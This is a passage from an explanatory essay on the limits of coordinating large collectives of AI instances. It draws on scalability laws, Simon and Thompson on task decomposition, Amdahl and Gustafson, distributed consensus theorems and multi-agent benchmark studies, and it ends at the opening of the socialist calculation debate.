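In Van Zandt's model, there is a most efficient size as long as managers cost something, and it shrinks when conditions change faster. If AI managers read 100 times as fast as humans but direct workers who also act 100 times as fast, just as much will have happened by the time a report reaches the top. Speed alone therefore does not make a larger organisation more efficient. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) made a similar point about computers, which help a firm process information but also speed up its competitors. A collective would still gain from speed where its surroundings keep their old pace, as crops, courts and building sites mostly do.

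Delay does not always make large organisations less efficient. Van Zandt and Radner point out that a large firm can use what it learns about one market to forecast others, and that independent fluctuations in different markets partly cancel out. These advantages sometimes outweigh the delay. Where they do not, a large firm cannot avoid the disadvantage by copying small firms' methods. Each division would forecast only its own demand, so someone would have to combine the forecasts, which would become more out of date in the meantime. If the firm left them uncombined, its divisions would effectively be separate firms.

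### Gunther's scalability law

Engineers meet the same problem when they add processors or users to a computer system. Gunther, in *How to Quantify Scalability*, describes a formula he first published in 1993, which gives the output of N workers as a multiple of what one worker produces:

C(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The number α measures queuing for something that workers share. In the example based on Cursor's first browser team, an agent needs a lock for four minutes in every ten, so α is 0.4. The number β measures the overhead of keeping workers consistent with each other through direct exchanges between pairs, for instance when one changes a plan that the others are using. Its term contains N(N − 1), twice the number of pairs, so it eventually outweighs everything else as N grows.

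| Workers | Output with α = 0.01 and β = 0.0001 | Output with α = 0.01 and β = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 33.6 | 50.3 |
| 1,000 | 9.0 | 91.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 99.0 |

Output peaks when N is the square root of (1 − α)/β. In the middle column, the peak is near 100 workers, who produce about as much as 34 would without overhead. Ten thousand workers produce no more than one worker alone. If β is zero, as in the last column, output never falls as workers are added, but it can never pass 1/α, or 100 workers' worth. The formula then becomes Amdahl's law, which engineers use for tasks that are only partly divisible.

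More efficient communication raises output, but less than proportionally. Cutting β to a hundredth of its value in the middle column would move the peak from about 100 workers to about 1,000 and raise the highest output from 34 workers' worth to 83. A million workers would produce only a third of a million workers' worth even if α were one millionth and β one trillionth. A collective can get close to such low values only if nearly all its members work without sharing anything or keeping up with each other. Cursor's last design moved in that direction by giving each worker its own copy of the code.

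The law fits many computer systems, but it applies to organisations only by analogy. *Applying the Universal Scalability Law to organisations* (2015) uses it to give practical advice, such as involving as few people as possible in each decision. Gunther recommends taking at least half a dozen measurements at different sizes to estimate α and β, and warns that an engineer cannot work out what to fix from those two numbers. Neither Cursor nor OpenAI has published such measurements, so the values in the table are only illustrations. A better design could change both α and β.

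### What happened when researchers enlarged teams of agents?

In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) had teams of 1 to 32 agents write eight web applications, keeping the model, instructions and roles the same. Tokens per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents (six for a cinema booking system), then rose.

Eight is not necessarily the best team size, because tokens per agent measure neither the quality of the application nor the time it took. They can fall just because each agent has a smaller share of the same job. Total tokens rose throughout, so a single agent used the fewest. If eight agents each use half as many tokens as a single agent would, the team still uses four times as many. Wu and colleagues also could not separate the tokens that agents spent on communication from those they spent on the work itself.

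A separate test on five applications used a system that sent most communication through a coordinator, so the number of channels grew only in proportion to the team. The system completed 84% of the required functions on average, compared with 51% for MetaGPT, an older system with specialised roles. It called its agents 10 times per application to MetaGPT's 15, but used four times as many tokens and took almost six times as long. In a comparison with the coding agent Claude Code, it completed 86% of the functions and Claude Code 82%. The two used about the same number of tokens, but the coordinated system took a third longer. Reducing the number of channels is evidently not enough to make a team fast or keep its token use low.

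*Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) measured accuracy. One to eight copies of a model discussed an exam question for three rounds, and each copy read all earlier messages before replying. The number of tokens grew with the square of the number of copies. Four copies take 12 turns and read earlier messages 66 times in total, while eight take 24 turns and read them 276 times.

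As teams grew, accuracy usually rose and then fell with the larger models, and only fell with the small ones. The length of a conversation might by itself confuse a model, so Li and colleagues repeated the test with filler text that kept the total length constant. Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy in abstract algebra still rose from 61% with two agents to 73% with four, then fell to 65% with eight. Each score is based on 17 questions asked three times, so the fall from 73% to 65% is a difference of four answers out of 51. Some other falls were larger. In one philosophy discussion, teams of four or five filled the conversation with apologies and praise, and some members introduced a mistaken interpretation that the others had to deal with.

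The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may handle discussion better. The questions also suit a single agent, since none can be split into parts for eight agents to work on separately. The extra agents could contribute only by talking, so the test shows the drawbacks of conversation with little of the benefit of dividing work. Li and colleagues cite another system, MacNet, in which each agent passed its work only to certain others. Its performance kept improving as the team grew to hundreds of agents or more, though more and more slowly.

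### Could instances share their internal states instead?

Prompt caching stores the numbers that a model calculates as it reads, called the KV cache. An instance could send its cache to another instance instead of writing a report, and the receiver could carry on as if it had read everything the sender had. *Beyond tokens* (2026) surveys such methods, along with systems that send other internal numbers. If the receiver gets the sender's whole internal state, there seems to be nothing left to misunderstand or summarise, which is part of what Patel had in mind when he predicted firms without miscommunication.

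Passing whole caches between agents has shown promising early results. According to *KVMARK* (2026), a system called LatentMAS that does this was more accurate on tests of mathematics, common sense and programming than teams that communicate in text, without further training. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes how to renumber the positions in a cache so that a second agent can join it to its own instructions. This could remove the need for instances to reprocess text that others have already processed.

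These methods are simplest to use between copies of one model, because a different model would not store the same numbers. *Agent Primitives* limits its experiments to agents that share a model for this reason. An AI collective that mixes cheap and expensive models would need some form of translation between them.

Caches are also very large. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models that Li and colleagues tested, stores about 330,000 bytes for each token, while a token takes about four bytes as text. A 500-token report is therefore about 2,000 bytes as text and over 160 million bytes as a cache. Researchers are trying to send less of the cache. *KVMARK* cites a method that keeps only 10% to 20% of the positions, and *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) proposes sending only one of the model's many layers. But choosing what to leave out is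 a form of summarising, and the sender may not know what the receiver will need.

People cannot read a cache either, so they lose the readable record that makes it easy to check what one agent told another. *KVMARK* proposes a hidden mark that would reveal whether someone altered a cache in transit.

A shared cache takes up as much of the receiver's context as the text would, so a planner with many workers still can't fit all their full records. Sharing internal states reduces the computation each exchange needs and perhaps makes it more accurate, which lowers β in Gunther's formula. But a million instances that all need to exchange something with one another still form about 5 × 10^11 pairs.

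## How far can research and strategic work be divided?

A collective can avoid most communication if its members work on parts of a task that barely affect each other. Whether a task has such parts depends on the task, and members can't change that by sharing a goal or reading quickly.

### Tasks with walls between their parts

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system nearly decomposable if its main parts affect each other only weakly. His example is a building with good insulation between the rooms and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles in each room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to reach a common temperature. Each room's temperature therefore hardly depends on the other rooms over a few hours, and over several days it depends on them only through their average temperatures.

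Simon compared the boundaries between an organisation's departments to the walls between these rooms. If 1,000 instances work in 100 groups of ten, only 4,500 of the 499,500 pairs of instances are in the same group. The groups can work alone for a while and then exchange summaries, as long as the links between their parts of the task are weak.

Simon also described a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. Someone trying combinations blindly would need 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to 500. If a million agents each have a copy of the safe and divide the search, they still need an average of 50 trillion attempts each without clicks. With clicks, 1,000 agents can test every setting of every dial at once, so the other 999,000 are not needed.

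Research is easier to divide when agents can check partial results separately, as when they use Lean to verify individual steps in a proof. But Lean cannot confirm that a step leads to the final theorem, so choosing which steps to attempt is harder to divide.

### Three kinds of dependence

In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson distinguished three ways in which parts of an organisation depend on each other. Dependence is pooled when units work separately and the organisation combines their results at the end. OpenAI's 4,000 separate mathematical problems are an example. Common rules are enough to coordinate such work. Dependence is sequential when one unit needs another's output before it can start, so the work needs a schedule. For example, OpenAI's model could not translate the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean until other agents had found the proof.

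Dependence is reciprocal when each unit needs the other's output. An aircraft's wing designers need to know how heavy the engines will be, while the engine designers need to know how much thrust the wings will require. The two groups have to keep adjusting to each other, so reciprocal work needs the most communication.

Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati (2020), in *The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design*, explain that managers traditionally gave the most closely connected tasks to one person, who could settle any conflicts alone, and left only weak connections between jobs. This requires managers to understand the connections before work begins. Raveendran and colleagues point out that in modern organisations many connections appear only during the work. Research is an extreme case, because anyone who knew how all the parts of an unsolved problem fitted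 together would already have much of the solution.

### What the serial fraction does to a million workers

The serial fraction, s, is the share of a task whose steps must be done one after another. Under Amdahl's law, N workers can finish the task 1/(s + (1 − s)/N) times as fast as one worker.

| Workers | Speed-up if 5% is serial | If 1% is serial | If 0.1% is serial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
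| 1,000 | 19.6 | 91 | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 20.0 | 100 | 999 |

Suppose one worker needs 20 weeks for a project, including one week of steps that must be done in sequence. A million workers could finish the other 19 weeks of work in about 11 seconds, but the project would still take them just over a week.

The computer engineer Gene Amdahl (1967) made this argument without a formula. About 40% of the instructions computers executed were for managing data, and this work seemed to be sequential. Amdahl thought engineers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. He concluded that parallel processing could raise a computer's output to only five to seven times the sequential rate, and that effort spent on it was wasted unless the sequential part also became faster.

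In an AI collective with 1,000 instances and a serial fraction of 5%, doubling the number of instances raises the speed-up from 19.6 to 19.8, while running the serial steps twice as fast raises it to 38.5. Faster instances therefore help much more than additional ones, provided that the serial steps consist of thinking. If those steps consist of waiting for a crop to grow or patients to recover, neither faster nor additional instances will help much.

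Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, objected that people with a bigger computer usually take on a bigger problem. His laboratory ran three physics programs on 1,024 processors, with serial fractions of 0.4% to 0.8%. Amdahl's formula would allow speed-ups of only 112 to 201, but the laboratory reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021, which it achieved by enlarging the problems along with the computer. Gustafson's formula for the speed-up is N + (1 − N)s′, where N is the number of processors and s′ is the serial share of the time on the parallel machine.

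The two formulas apply to different cases. Suppose a forecast needs one hour of serial work and 19 hours of divisible work, a serial fraction of 5%. A million instances can make that forecast only 20 times as fast as one instance. But in the original 20 hours, they could make a forecast a million times as detailed, with 19 million hours of divisible work, which would take a single instance about 950,000 times as long.

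Gustafson's reply holds only if the serial part stays the same size as the problem grows. If one instance had to spend a second reconciling each worker's results with the rest, a million workers would add 278 hours to the 20-hour forecast. The bigger problem must also be worth solving. A hospital that needs a diagnosis today gains little from a study of a million other patients. Research also has what the economist Philip Trammell calls a parallelisation ceiling, the most effort it can use productively at one time with current tools.

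### When did teams beat a single agent?

In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of the task with 260 combinations of model, benchmark and team design. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, and compared a single agent with four kinds of team. Members of an independent team worked alone, and the system joined their answers without comparing them. A centralised team had an orchestrator that divided the work and checked the results. A decentralised team debated as equals, and a hybrid team combined an orchestrator with direct contact between members. The single agent and the teams had the same total computation budget, an average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per attempt.

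The table shows the single agent's average score and how much higher or lower two of the team designs scored in relation to it.

| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +0.2% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −14.9% | −3.1% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
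| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70.0% | −50.3% |

Records of individual runs help explain the two extremes. To analyse a merger, a centralised team had one agent read news about regulation, another read company filings and a third assess the effect on operations, and the orchestrator combined their findings. The average score of centralised teams on financial tasks rose to 63.1%. In Minecraft, a single agent could build a stone wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see. Only a third agent did necessary work, and the team used much of its budget on messages.

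Decentralised teams did best in web research (+9.2%) and office tasks (+5.6%). Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams scored 0.3% lower than single agents.

Kim and colleagues also estimate that adding agents starts to hurt performance once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Part of the reason is that a high score leaves less room for improvement, since a team can raise a score of 90% by at most a ninth. The threshold matched 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software repair and command-line work, but it is better treated as a rule of thumb. In office tasks, decentralised teams did better than a single agent that already scored 62.9%. When the researchers allowed for the similarity of results from the same benchmark, the estimated effect behind the threshold was no longer statistically significant.

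Checking made a large difference to how errors spread. According to the paper, independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised teams. These figures estimate the extra computation caused by coordination failures, not the increase in wrong answers. Independent teams failed in 63% of attempts and single agents in 53%, a failure rate only about 1.2 times as high. The amplification figure did not significantly predict a team's score once the researchers accounted for other measures of coordination.

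The largest teams had nine agents, so the study provides little evidence about teams of thousands. Its formula for predicting scores has a cross-validated R² of 0.373, so it explains about 37% of the variation in results it was not fitted to. It was better at choosing between designs, picking the best one in 87% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now out of date. The study also held total computing fixed, so it shows whether to divide a given amount among several agents, but a developer with more hardware can add agents without giving each one less time to think.

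Other comparisons also favor single agents. *PACE* (2026) compiled 360 published comparisons between teams and a single model allowed several attempts. The teams scored about five percentage points lower on average, though they did better in 24% of the comparisons. *Silo-Bench* (2026) divided the information needed to solve a problem among the agents in a team. Teams of two had success rates 15% to 49% lower than a single agent with all the information, and teams of 50 had rates 80% to 100% lower on the harder problems. The agents collected the information but failed to combine it.

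Dividing sequential work can still make it more reliable, even if it doesn't make it faster. Simon illustrated this with two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts. Tempus's unfinished watch falls apart whenever a customer telephones, while Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts and loses only the one he is working on. With a 1% chance of a call each time a part is added, Tempus needs about 2,000 times as long as Hora (Simon's rough estimate was 4,000). *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) describes a similar gain for AI. An agent can become less accurate as its context fills, so dividing a long task among several agents that each do a few steps may work better, provided little information is lost between them. The paper cites a system that completed a million-step task without error by treating every step as a separate subtask.

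### Decisions that nobody states

Agents can also clash when each has done its own part well. Yan (2025), who works at the coding-agent company Cognition, argued in *Don't Build Multi-Agents* that every action carries implicit decisions. In his example, two agents build a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. Even if both read the full instructions, they may choose different visual styles because neither can see the other's choices. A planner could specify the style in advance, but it cannot foresee every such choice.

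Suppose any two parallel tasks have a 1% chance of containing decisions that clash. Ten tasks form 45 pairs, so if clashes occur independently, the chance of at least one is about 36%. With 300 tasks, the expected number of clashes is about 450. If only tasks in the same group of ten can clash, it falls to about 14. Copies of one model may make the same choice more often than two people would, but copies that have read different material may still choose differently.

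Yan therefore recommended a single agent that does everything in order. He thought agents would learn to work together as they got better at communicating with people, and that this would probably need no special effort.

Yan had partly changed his mind ten months later. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) reports that Cognition now uses several agents on one task, but usually lets only one of them change the code while the others advise it. One of these advisers, a reviewer, checks the finished code and finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. It works best when it has not seen the coding agent's context, because it then questions choices that the coding agent took for granted. The reviewer's independence is useful because its findings cannot conflict with the code until the coding agent acts on them.

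Cognition also has manager agents that divide larger jobs among other agents. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they had little context on, and wrote as if their workers had all the same information they did. Workers did not pass on findings that affected each other's tasks. Cognition had to work on each of these problems separately. Yan still calls unstructured swarms "mostly a distraction".

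Cursor built a browser with hundreds of agents changing the code at once, which seems to contradict Yan. He replies that such demonstrations have a simple test of success, which most real software lacks. One of Cursor's agents also made the kind of decision he warned about when it added a ready-made JavaScript engine while others were building one.

### Dividing a campaign against a rival

Suppose a company that makes electric vans wants to enter a country where one rival dominates the market. Its campaign would take a single AI instance 10,000 hours, divided as follows.

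| Part of the campaign | Hours | Dependence | Can many instances share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering intelligence on the rival, customers and regulations | 4,000 | Pooled | Yes |
| Working out scenarios for the rival's response | 3,000 | Pooled, given common assumptions | Yes |
| Drafting contracts, advertisements and manuals | 2,900 | Pooled, given one plan | Yes, once the plan exists |
| Choosing one line | 50 | Reciprocal | They can advise, but one must choose |
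| Timing the launch | 10 | Sequential | No |
| Reacting to the rival | 40 | Sequential | Only by preparing in advance |

The last three parts take 100 hours, so the serial fraction is 1%. A thousand instances could finish the work in 110 hours and a million in just over 100. The company would need 1,000 times as much hardware to save those ten hours.

Intelligence gathering divides well for the same reason as the merger analysis that Kim and colleagues describe. One instance can study the rival's suppliers while another reads the safety rules. The condition, given in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026), is that each agent can solve its part from its own observations. The work then takes as long as its slowest part, plus the time to assign the work and combine the results. But if one instance discovers that the rival is about to launch a cheaper van, many of the scenarios and drafts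 become useless, and someone has to identify which ones.

Choosing a line means settling on a price, a range of vans, a group of customers and a way of selling that fit together. If one group of instances sets a low price while another promises free repairs for ten years, the company may lose money on every van, though either decision could be sensible alone. As with the safe without clicks, nobody can tell whether the price is right until the other choices are in place. Four choices with three options each give only 81 combinations, so a separate instance can assess each one. Twenty such choices give about 3.5 billion combinations, which is nearly 3,500 for each of a million instances. The instances can compare many more plans than a human board could, but the company still has to commit to one.

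The launch date depends on when the last permit and the last parts arrive, and on when the rival is least prepared. Instances can monitor all three conditions at once, but they cannot launch until the slowest one is met. If groups launched in different cities as each became ready, the first launch would warn the rival about the rest.

The company also has to wait for its rival to react. If the rival takes two weeks to answer each move, three rounds take six weeks however many instances the company has. The instances can use that time to prepare. If the rival has ten plausible answers in each round, there are 1,000 possible sequences of answers over three rounds and a million over six, so a million instances could each prepare a plan for one six-round sequence. Each further round would need ten times as many instances. Kim and colleagues mention a similar method for AI teams, in which agents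 pursue several branches at once and discard those that prove unnecessary, using more computation to save time. Prepared plans let the company respond immediately, unless the rival does something that none of them covers.

The company could also follow Gustafson and enter 50 countries at once, with a separate team of instances for each. That works well if the markets have different rivals. If the same rival is present in all 50, a price cut in one country affects how the rival behaves in the others, so the 50 campaigns need a common strategy.

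## What limits does distance put on a collective spread over many data centres?

A collective that outgrows one data centre has to send some of its messages a long way. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second. New York and London are about 5,570 kilometres apart, so a message and its reply take at least 56 milliseconds, and longer in practice because cables do not follow the shortest route. Even at the speed of light in a vacuum, the round trip would take 37 milliseconds.

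A person typing 40 words a minute produces less than a twentieth of a word in 56 milliseconds. An instance that writes 100 tokens a second produces about six tokens, and one that writes 10,000 a second produces about 560, roughly a page of text.

### Faster workers lose more to distance

Suppose an instance in New York writes 1,000 tokens and then needs an answer from London before it can continue. The table includes only the travel time of the messages.

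| Tokens written per second | Time to write 1,000 tokens | Time waiting for London | Share of time spent waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 seconds | 56 milliseconds | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 100 milliseconds | 56 milliseconds | 36% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 millisecond | 56 milliseconds | 98% |

Between the first row and the last, the instance becomes 10,000 times faster, but it finishes its work only about 176 times as fast. It can lose less time by doing other work while it waits. The developer can also put instances that constantly need each other's answers in the same building, where a round trip over a kilometre of fibre takes ten microseconds.

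The delay depends on how far apart the instances are, not how many there are. No round trip on Earth needs more than about 200 milliseconds by the shortest route. The outside world usually responds much more slowly. The van company's rival took two weeks to answer each move, long enough for more than 21 million round trips between New York and London. Distance matters most when the collective has to make many joint decisions in quick succession.

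### Can two sites be certain that they agree?

Messages can also get lost. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, analyse the problem of two generals who will win only if they attack together. They can communicate only by a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn, but will not attack without knowing that B received the message. B therefore sends a confirmation, but will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so A has to confirm the confirmation, and so on.

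No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan worked with three delivered messages but not with two. The general who sent the third message would attack without knowing whether it had arrived, so the other general would have to attack even if it was lost. Two messages would then have been enough. The same argument reduces two messages to one and one to none, but with no messages B would never have heard of the plan.

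The generals need common knowledge of the attack. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds only one of these levels. Halpern and Moses prove that messages cannot create common knowledge if they may get lost. Even if every message arrives, a small uncertainty about when it arrives also prevents common knowledge, unless the members share a clock.

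Most work does not need such certainty. If each messenger has an independent 90% chance of getting through, A can send ten and attack, with only a one in ten billion chance that B never receives the plan. Halpern and Moses also show that members can act within a short interval of each other if messages arrive within known time limits.

A group can also have common knowledge from the start, as licensed drivers do about the meaning of a red light. If a developer gives every instance the same plan before it begins running, sites with accurate clocks can launch a product together at six o'clock without exchanging messages. Cancelling the launch is harder, because a site that does not receive the cancellation will launch anyway.

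### Why can one silent machine block a decision?

Consensus means that separate machines agree on one value, or on one order of events, despite delays and failures. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1985), in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process*, proved that no deterministic procedure can guarantee it in an asynchronous system if even one machine may stop working. In such a system every message arrives eventually, but there is no limit on how long it takes, and the machines have no synchronised clocks. The other machines therefore cannot tell whether an unresponsive machine has stopped or is only slow. If the Singapore site stops responding, the other sites can wait, perhaps for ever, or go ahead and risk contradicting a decision already made there.

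The proof begins by supposing that the machines' opening votes always settle the result. If a set of votes that leads to "no" is changed one vote at a time until the result is "yes", then at some point a single machine's vote must change the result. But if that machine stops before it sends anything, the others receive the same messages whichever way it voted, and must reach the same result. This contradicts the supposition, so some set of opening votes must leave the result open. Fischer and colleagues then show that from any open position, some order of delivering the messages leads to another open position, so an unlucky order can postpone the decision for ever.

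The theorem does not make this likely. Fischer and colleagues conclude that designers need more realistic assumptions about timing or less demanding goals, such as finishing with probability 1. Paxos and Raft, two widely used consensus procedures, never let the machines settle on two different values, but do not guarantee that the machines will finish. Each decision needs a majority, and any two majorities share at least one member, so a later majority cannot overlook an earlier decision. With five machines, any three can decide, and the system survives two failures. If the leader is silent for too long, the others elect a new one. They sometimes replace a leader that was only slow, which wastes time but does no other harm.

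When a network splits into parts that cannot communicate, for example because a cable breaks, a system cannot both keep its data consistent and answer every request. Consistent here means that everyone sees the latest version, as if there were only one copy. Eric Brewer proposed this result, known as the CAP theorem, and Seth Gilbert and Nancy Lynch later proved it. Suppose Singapore loses its connection and an instance there tries to change a shared record. If the system accepts the change, London's copy is out of date, and if it refuses, the instance cannot do its work.

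Google's Spanner, a database that runs across many data centres, is designed to stay consistent when the network splits. The part with a majority carries on, and users in the other part have to wait. They seldom notice, because Google runs its own network, typically with at least three separate fibres to each data centre. By 2017 Spanner was available more than 99.999% of the time, or less than about five minutes of interruption a year. A collective that rents its connections, or whose enemies cut cables, could not count on such reliability.

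### How many faulty members can a collective tolerate?

A machine that sends false messages is harder to deal with than one that stops. Computer scientists call the first kind of fault Byzantine, whether a bug, a damaged chip or an intruder causes it. In 1980, Marshall Pease, Robert Shostak and Leslie Lamport proved that a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to reach agreement despite f Byzantine ones.

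If up to f of n members may be Byzantine, the group must be able to decide after n − f replies, because those f members may stay silent. But the silent members may instead be honest and slow, in which case f of the replies may be false and only n − 2f honest. The honest replies outnumber the false ones only if n is greater than 3f, so four members can tolerate one Byzantine member, and a million can tolerate 333,333. Digital signatures allow smaller groups if message delays have a known limit.

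The protection this gives depends on whether members fail independently. Suppose each member has a 1% chance of being faulty. If the faults are independent, a group of four, which can tolerate one faulty member, has about a 0.06% chance of containing two or more. A group of seven can tolerate two, and its chance of having three or more is about 0.003%. But if every member runs the same model and the fault is in the model, the chance of too many failures is 1% however large the group is. Copies in other data centres protect a collective against fires and power cuts, but not against a mistake they all make or a trick that works on all of them. Spanner's two largest outages up to 2017 both came from software bugs that affected every copy of a database at once.

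Mixing models from different developers helps, but perhaps not much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same errors, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At that correlation, averaging three equally good forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, whereas at 0.2 the reduction would be 53%.

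Small models also have trouble reaching agreement by conversation. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) had teams of Qwen3 models choose a whole number between 0 and 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another, and in the main test none was trying to cause trouble. Only 41.6% of runs ended with all the agents agreeing on a number that one of them had started with. The share fell from 46.6% in teams of four to 33.3% in teams of 16, and most failed runs ran out of time.

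Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, found similar failures in teams of a small Llama model, even when there were few enough saboteurs to satisfy the 3f + 1 rule. When they had a program discard the highest and lowest proposals before the agents saw them, almost every team agreed. The saboteurs proposed extreme numbers, though, and less extreme ones might have got past the program. More capable models may do better, but a collective has little reason to rely on conversation to reach agreement when ordinary software can run Paxos or Raft.

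### How can a collective avoid having to agree?

Engineers who build large systems try to use agreement as little as possible. *Keeping CALM* (Hellerstein and Alvaro, 2019) cites databases that spend up to 90% of their time waiting for coordination, and a database without coordination that ran more than 100 times as fast.

A collective can give each item a single owner. If only the London data centre may change the European price list, it does not need to consult anyone. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) tested clear ownership with teams of up to five agents and sets of 20 programming tasks. The median speed was 1.36 times that of a single agent when the researchers assigned the tasks in advance, and 0.88 times when the agents chose their own. Agents that chose their own tasks overwrote each other's files and started tasks before the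 work these depended on existed. Their teams had a median of 19 failed tests, compared with 4 for the teams with assigned tasks.

The drawback of fixed ownership is that no other agent can take over from a slow owner. In teams with assigned tasks, the slowest agent in a round typically took 2.64 seconds longer than the average, compared with 1.42 seconds when agents chose their own tasks. The longer delay is about 47 times the minimum round trip between New York and London, so uneven working speeds would have mattered far more than distance for these agents.

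Sites can also work from copies that may be out of date, which is usually harmless for a style guide but not for a bank balance. Agents can act on old information even when the database itself is perfectly consistent, because whatever they read stays in their context. *CoAgent* (2026) points out that an agent will keep using an old value after someone changes it unless the system notifies the agent or makes it read the value again. Having agents save their changes one at a time prevents some conflicts, but according to *S-Bus* (2026) it multiplies the delay by the number of agents. *Token Coherence* (2026) adapts a method from computer chips to resend a shared document to an agent only when its copy is out of date.

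Some operations need no agreement between sites because their order does not matter. If London adds one finding to a shared list and Singapore adds another, both sites end up with the same list whichever finding arrives first. Under the CALM theorem, which Hellerstein and Alvaro explain, a program can give consistent results without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that new information may add to its conclusions but never overturns any. Searching for a counterexample to a mathematical conjecture is monotonic, since one that London finds remains valid whatever Singapore reports. Concluding that nobody has found a counterexample is not monotonic, because a later report could overturn that conclusion, so London must first hear from every site.

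Designers can sometimes make more of a program monotonic. An online shop can keep one growing list of items a customer adds to a basket and another of items removed, so its servers can receive the changes in any order. The servers only have to make sure that no change is missing at checkout. *CodeCRDT* (2025) applies data structures of this kind to agents that write code together. These structures ensure that every agent ends up with the same text, but not that the combined program works.

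### One budget on three continents

Spending from a shared budget is not monotonic, because one purchase can make another unaffordable. Suppose a collective has instances in New York, London and Singapore that share a budget of $30 million.

Under strict consistency, each purchase goes through a leader in London, which approves it once either New York or Singapore has recorded it. New York is nearer, so approval takes at least 56 milliseconds. An instance in Singapore waits about 165 milliseconds, because its request and the answer also have to travel between Singapore and London. The leader can approve thousands of requests in one batch, so distance delays each answer without limiting the number of purchases.

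Under loose consistency, each site checks its own copy of the balance, buys at once and tells the others afterwards. If all three copies show $30 million and each site spends $20 million within the same tenth of a second, together they overspend by $30 million. The collective then has to try to cancel some of the orders, which the sellers may not allow. Hellerstein and Alvaro note that online shops accept a similar risk when they sell an item without checking the stock everywhere, and that they send an apology and a voucher if it has run out.

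The collective can avoid both the wait and the overspending by dividing the money in advance. Balegas, Serra and colleagues developed this method for databases with copies in several places in *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015). Each site can spend $10 million without asking anyone. If it runs short, it asks another site to transfer part of that site's share. Adding money to the budget needs no coordination, as *Just-Right Consistency* (2018) points out.

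| Arrangement | Shortest wait in Singapore | Can the sites overspend? | If Singapore loses its connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict consistency | about 165 milliseconds | No | It cannot spend |
| Loose consistency | none | Yes | It can spend, but may overspend |
| Budget divided in advance | none within its share | No | It can spend only what is left of its share |

Dividing the budget can leave money idle at one site while another needs it. The instances in Singapore cannot make a $15 million purchase without a transfer, even if those in London have no plans for their own $10 million. Finer divisions make this worse. If 1,000 groups of instances each hold $30,000, none of them can spend $50,000 without asking another group for money.

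Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, prove that sites cut off from each other can safely keep spending only if each already has an exclusive share of the budget. They also show how AI agents can overspend even a divided budget. For example, two agents may be allowed one payment each. The first agent makes its payment. The second sends its own, but the reply gets lost, so the program in charge assumes that the agent has stopped working and returns its allowance to the budget. The first agent spends that allowance too, and then the second agent's payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. To prevent this, the program must keep the money reserved until it has proof that the payment failed, however long that takes.

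## Can a central AI know enough to direct millions of workers?

A collective can divide a budget among its sites with simple arithmetic, but deciding what to buy takes far more knowledge, much of it scattered among the instances that do the work. Patel imagines a central AI that learns from everything its copies see and plans for the whole firm. Economists have long argued over whether anyone could plan a whole economy this way, in the socialist calculation debate.

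### The socialist calculation debate

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), Mises argued that a socialist state could decide what it wanted but not how best to produce it. Its planners can easily see that 1,000 hectolitres of wine are better than 800. But to decide whether to build a railway, they must weigh the labour, iron and coal it would use against the transport costs it would save. They cannot add hours of labour to tonnes of coal without prices. These prices arise when owners trade the means of production, which cannot happen if the state owns them all. Mises accepted that planners could do without this calculation if nothing ever changed.

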